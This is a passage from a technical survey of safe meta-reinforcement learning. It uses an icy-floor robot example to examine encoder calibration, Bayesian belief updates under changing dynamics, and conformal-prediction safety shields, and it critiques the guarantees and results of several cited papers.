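More evidence usually corrects a wrong prior, but it may not correct an encoder that misinterprets evidence. If the encoder treats slow steps like clean fast ones, each slow step halves the odds of ice. After four slow steps, the reported belief in ice is 0.015, although the robot has learned nothing about whether there is ice.

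An encoder is calibrated if the floor is icy in a fraction $p$ of the cases where it reports a probability $p$ of ice. The designer can check this in a simulator, where the true floor is known. A thousand reports of 0.02 should include about 20 icy floors, and finding 200 would reveal the error above. If the latent variable has no readable meaning, the designer can check the safety critic the same way, since actions with a predicted safety value of 0.99 should fail about once in a hundred cases. The check should separate short contexts from long ones, or accurate reports late in the episode may hide bad ones from the first few steps. Calibration isn't enough on its own, because an encoder that always reports 0.2 is calibrated if a fifth of floors are icy, yet it can't tell the agent which ones are.

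Agents that act directly on their history don't report a belief that can be checked, but some can adjust their behaviour at meta-test. In *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, Han, Kim and Lee (2026) have a pretrained transformer generate several imagined trajectories. Their system selects those that satisfy a Lyapunov condition, a test from control theory for whether a system stays within a safe region. It then adds them to the transformer's input without changing the transformer's parameters. They report lower cost and fewer failures on standard simulated benchmarks. But the imagined trajectories come from the same pretrained agent, so if it mistakes ice for a dry floor, a dangerous trajectory may pass the test.

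### A floor that freezes

Suppose a robot has nine steps left after a probe shows that the floor is dry. Before each step, the floor has a 0.05 chance of freezing, and once frozen it stays frozen. If the robot's model leaves out freezing, the robot sets its belief in ice to 0. Bayes' rule multiplies that 0 by the probability of each new outcome, so later evidence cannot raise it. If the robot slips, the formula divides 0 by 0 and gives no updated belief. A robot that keeps its old belief and goes fast throughout slips 0.99 times on average, while its model predicts no slips.

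The remedy is to allow for a change before each action. If $b$ is the belief after the last outcome, the belief before the next action is

$$\tilde b=b+0.05\,(1-b),$$

and Bayes' rule then applies to $\tilde b$. After the probe, $\tilde b$ is 0.05 and a fast step has a safety value of 0.975. One clean fast step lowers the belief to 0.026, and the chance of freezing raises it again to 0.074. If the clean steps continue, $\tilde b$ climbs towards 0.1, where each clean step lowers the belief by as much as the chance of freezing raises it. The safety value of a fast step therefore approaches 0.95 from above, and a filter set at 0.95 never stops the robot. A filter set at 0.96 stops it before the third fast step. Slow steps provide no evidence, so after two of them $\tilde b$ is 0.143 and the robot needs a new probe before the filter set at 0.95 lets it go fast.

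The table compares policies for the nine steps, averaged over whether and when the floor freezes.

| Policy after the first probe | Expected reward | Expected slips |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 9 | 0.99 |
| Fast until the first slip, then slow | 8.22 | 0.33 |
| Fast and probe in turn, then slow once ice appears | 4.72 | 0.13 |
| Always slow | 3.6 | 0 |

Treating a slip as evidence of ice prevents two-thirds of the falls. Probing after every fast step prevents more than half of the remaining falls but lowers the reward by 3.5. A limit on every task must now hold no matter when the floor freezes. If it freezes before the first of the nine steps, the robot that runs until its first slip incurs a cost of 0.998.

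A learned encoder must be able to represent such a change. PEARL's encoder ignores the order of transitions, so ten dry steps followed by ten icy ones give the same latent distribution as the reverse. A recurrent encoder can distinguish the two, but meta-training encourages this only if it includes tasks that change.

### Context-aware planning

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) combined task inference with safety constraints in CASRL, an early method described in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*. They assumed that the hidden dynamics change only between episodes and that the designer knows which states and actions are unsafe.

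CASRL uses two models. A prior model, trained in a simulator without disturbances, predicts the next state from the current state and action. A disturbance model predicts the prior model's error from the context of the current episode, using a Gaussian latent variable much as PEARL and VariBAD do. The planner simulates action sequences 20 steps ahead, heavily penalizes any that may reach an unsafe state, and chooses the one with the best CVaR. Each plan must also be safe according to the prior model alone, which protects the agent while the disturbance model is still inaccurate.

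That extra check is only as cautious as the prior model. In the floor example, the check would pass every fast step and add no protection if the prior model had been trained on dry floors. With a prior model trained on ice, it would block fast steps even after a probe had shown that the floor was dry.

In the first experiment, a cart had to swing a pole upright while keeping the pole's angle within a set range. The pole's length and mass and the cart's mass varied between 0.2 and 1.0, but the prior model was trained only on values of 0.6. In the second, a robot arm had to bring medicine to a moving patient's mouth without touching the patient. Over ten random seeds, CASRL got more reward and violated its constraints less often than a method that updates its model's parameters online. Removing the check against the prior model led to clearly more violations. After training, most of the remaining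 violations with the cart occurred at the extremes of the mass and length range, where the dynamics differed most from those of the prior model. With the arm, they occurred mostly when the patient's head moved forward quickly.

### What conformal prediction promises

CASRL relies on a learned model's estimate of its own uncertainty, which may be overconfident. Conformal prediction instead sets a safety margin from the model's errors on other data. Given $n$ such errors, let $\Gamma$ be the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$-th smallest. The next error is then at most $\Gamma$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

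The proof assumes the errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. With 100 past errors and $\delta=0.02$, $\Gamma$ is the 99th smallest. Ignoring ties, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks. It exceeds $\Gamma$ only if it is one of the two largest, so the chance of a miss is $2/101$, just under 2%. This holds even for a poor model, but the margin will be wide.

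However, *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) explains that the guarantee is an average over test cases and over the data used to set the margin. In the floor example, the prediction that the first fast step will be clean is right 90% of the time under the prior, so it satisfies a 90% guarantee, but it is right only half the time on ice. A cost limit that averages over tasks has the same weakness.

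A designer can calibrate a shield's threshold on dangerous cases alone. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a robot that may spill a bottle, using actions that led to spills. The guarantee is then about how often the shield catches such actions, but someone has to record failures first.

### A conformal shield for hidden dynamics

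In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand, Topcu and Feng combine a conformal margin with task inference. Their encoder predicts the next state as a weighted sum of $k$ fixed neural networks,

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t),$$

and finds the weights $b_i$ by least squares from transitions in the current episode. The policy receives the weights as a description of the task. Since they are a single best fit with no measure of doubt, the conformal margin has to account for all the uncertainty.

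When the robot is close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions and predicts where each leads. It scores each action by its predicted clearance minus $2L\Gamma_t$, where $L$ bounds how fast the clearance can change with its inputs and $\Gamma_t$ is the current conformal margin. It then chooses at random among the safe actions with the highest scores, or takes the best available action if none has a positive score. A separate training term discourages the policy from taking actions with high predicted costs.

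Kwon and his co-authors prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most $\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of steps at which no action passes the check. They set $\delta=0.02$, so if $\bar\epsilon$ were 0.05, the bound would be 0.069, or 69 unsafe steps in a thousand. The theorem assumes that the margin covers the prediction error with probability $1-\delta$, so it does not itself show that the calibration works.

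It also does not limit when the unsafe steps occur. During the first 100 steps of each episode, when the agent has the least information about its task, the system collects errors for calibration and runs without the conformal margin. A robot on a ten-step walk would never have the margin.

The main experiments used two simulated robots, Point and Car, in four tasks each. During training, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The harder tests used values outside this range, from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and had more obstacles. The shielded agents did well in these tests even though they had to infer the hidden parameters, while the baselines were given the true values.

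The figures from the end of training are less consistent. With 5 to 50 sampled actions, the full system had a lower rate of unsafe steps than its base algorithm in 19 of 32 combinations of robot, task and sample size. For Point in the Goal task, the rate fell from 2.50% to between 1.96% and 2.34%. In the Button task, it rose from 1.69% to as much as 2.43%. With PPO-Lagrangian as the base algorithm, Point's rate in the Circle task fell from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%, but the training term alone reduced it to 2.2%. The paper attributes the lack of a pattern partly to prediction errors, which can make the shield choose the wrong action even with a wide margin.

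### When the agent's actions decide what it sees

Conformal prediction loses its usual guarantee when the margin influences the agent's actions. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this circularity, in which a new margin changes the agent's path and therefore the errors it will observe. On the floor, slow steps never produce a surprise, so calibrating on them gives no information about fast ones. Even data on fast steps can mislead if they come from robots that slowed down after their first slip. A prediction that fast steps won't slip would meet a 97% target on those data but be right for only 90% of first steps on new floors.

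Choosing among predictions adds another bias. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control* that picking the most aggressive policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk the data understate, and the same applies to actions. If each of ten actions has an independent 2% chance of an error beyond the margin, the chance of at least one such error is 18%. A shield that prefers high scores is more likely to choose an action whose error makes it look safe.

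Kwon and his co-authors acknowledge that exchangeability fails in their setting and use adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the margin as new errors arrive. Guarantees for adaptive methods typically concern the long-run rate of misses. A rate of 2% allows 20 misses in a thousand steps, all of which could come just after the floor freezes. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) also requires the policy to be "eventually safe", so that after enough errors it can return to a situation where its predictions are better. Slow steps make this possible on the floor, but some tasks offer no way to return.

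Stronger guarantees are possible if the designer models how the agent's choices affect the data. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove that conformal prediction can in theory work without exchangeability. The general calculation is impractical, but they derive usable algorithms for several distribution shifts that agents cause by collecting their own data.

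*Conformal Policy Control* starts from data collected by a safe policy $\pi_0$ and weights each action by $\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the new policy and $x$ the situation. If the safe policy goes fast on one step in ten and the new policy goes fast on every step, each recorded fast step counts ten times. The method caps this ratio at a cautious level, then raises the cap as long as the estimated risk, corrected for limited data, stays within the limit. Under smoothness and stability conditions, this bounds the expected loss with finite data.

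The correction works because the agent knows how its own action probabilities will change, but it doesn't know how the floor will change. The method assumes a stationary environment and needs a safe policy that sometimes takes the action in question. The experiments covered medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, and none of them had a hidden task to infer over an episode.

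### Forecasting the next task

If tasks change in a predictable order, an agent can start each episode with a better prior. Suppose each floor has a 0.95 chance of being the same type as the last. After a dry floor, the prior for ice is 0.05 and a first fast step has a safety value of 0.975. After an icy floor, that value is 0.525.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) applies this idea to simulated driving. An encoder summarizes each episode in a vector that represents conditions such as traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers. A second network forecasts the vectors of later episodes, and conformal prediction puts an ellipsoid around each forecast. A third network predicts a low quantile of the car's future clearance, which is its distance from other vehicles minus a safe gap that grows with speed.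 The planner accepts a manoeuvre only if the predicted clearance stays above a margin for the worst context in the ellipsoid, which it approximates with a few samples. If no manoeuvre passes, the car takes a cautious action such as braking.

The proof assumes that the ellipsoid contains the true context with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and that the real clearance falls below its predicted quantile with probability at most $q$ at each step. If the planner finds an acceptable manoeuvre, the car keeps its margin for $n$ steps with probability at least $1-\alpha-nq$. With $\alpha=0.05$, $q=0.01$ and $n=10$, this is 0.85. Over 100 steps, the corresponding upper bound on the chance of a violation is 1.05, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

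The calibration can't detect systematic errors in the encoder, because it compares each forecast with the encoder's later estimate and not with the true context. If the encoder always encodes aggressive traffic as calm traffic, the forecasts can still match its estimates perfectly. The published planner also pairs the clearance $k$ steps ahead with the context forecast for $k$ episodes ahead, although the context stays fixed within an episode. The proof instead uses a single ellipsoid for the current episode.

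In the main experiment, a car had to merge into traffic, and the conditions persisted from one episode to the next with a probability between 0.5 and 1. Without the safety system, collision rates ranged from 5.4% to 19.1%. With it, they stayed below 1%. At a persistence of 0.7, Tomashevskiy tested the components separately:

| Version | Collision rate | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety system | 17.52% | 10.47 |
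| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint based on inferred context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecasting without conformal calibration | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full system | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Forecasting alone led to about a quarter fewer collisions than using the inferred context. Adding the conformal ellipsoid cut the remaining collisions by a factor of ten, so most of the improvement over context inference came from allowing for errors in the forecast. The results come from three random seeds.

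The system also reduced collisions on other road layouts, from 6.18% to 0.49% at intersections and from 7.94% to 0.35% on a racetrack. The reported highway figures, 11.76% and 0.34%, exactly match the averages of the detailed merging results, while the merging row lists 14.76% and 1.88%. The two rows may be swapped. If so, the gain on the unfamiliar highway was smaller than reported. In all these tests, as in those of CASRL and the conformal shield, hidden conditions changed only between episodes, so none of them covered a case like the floor that freezes during the walk.
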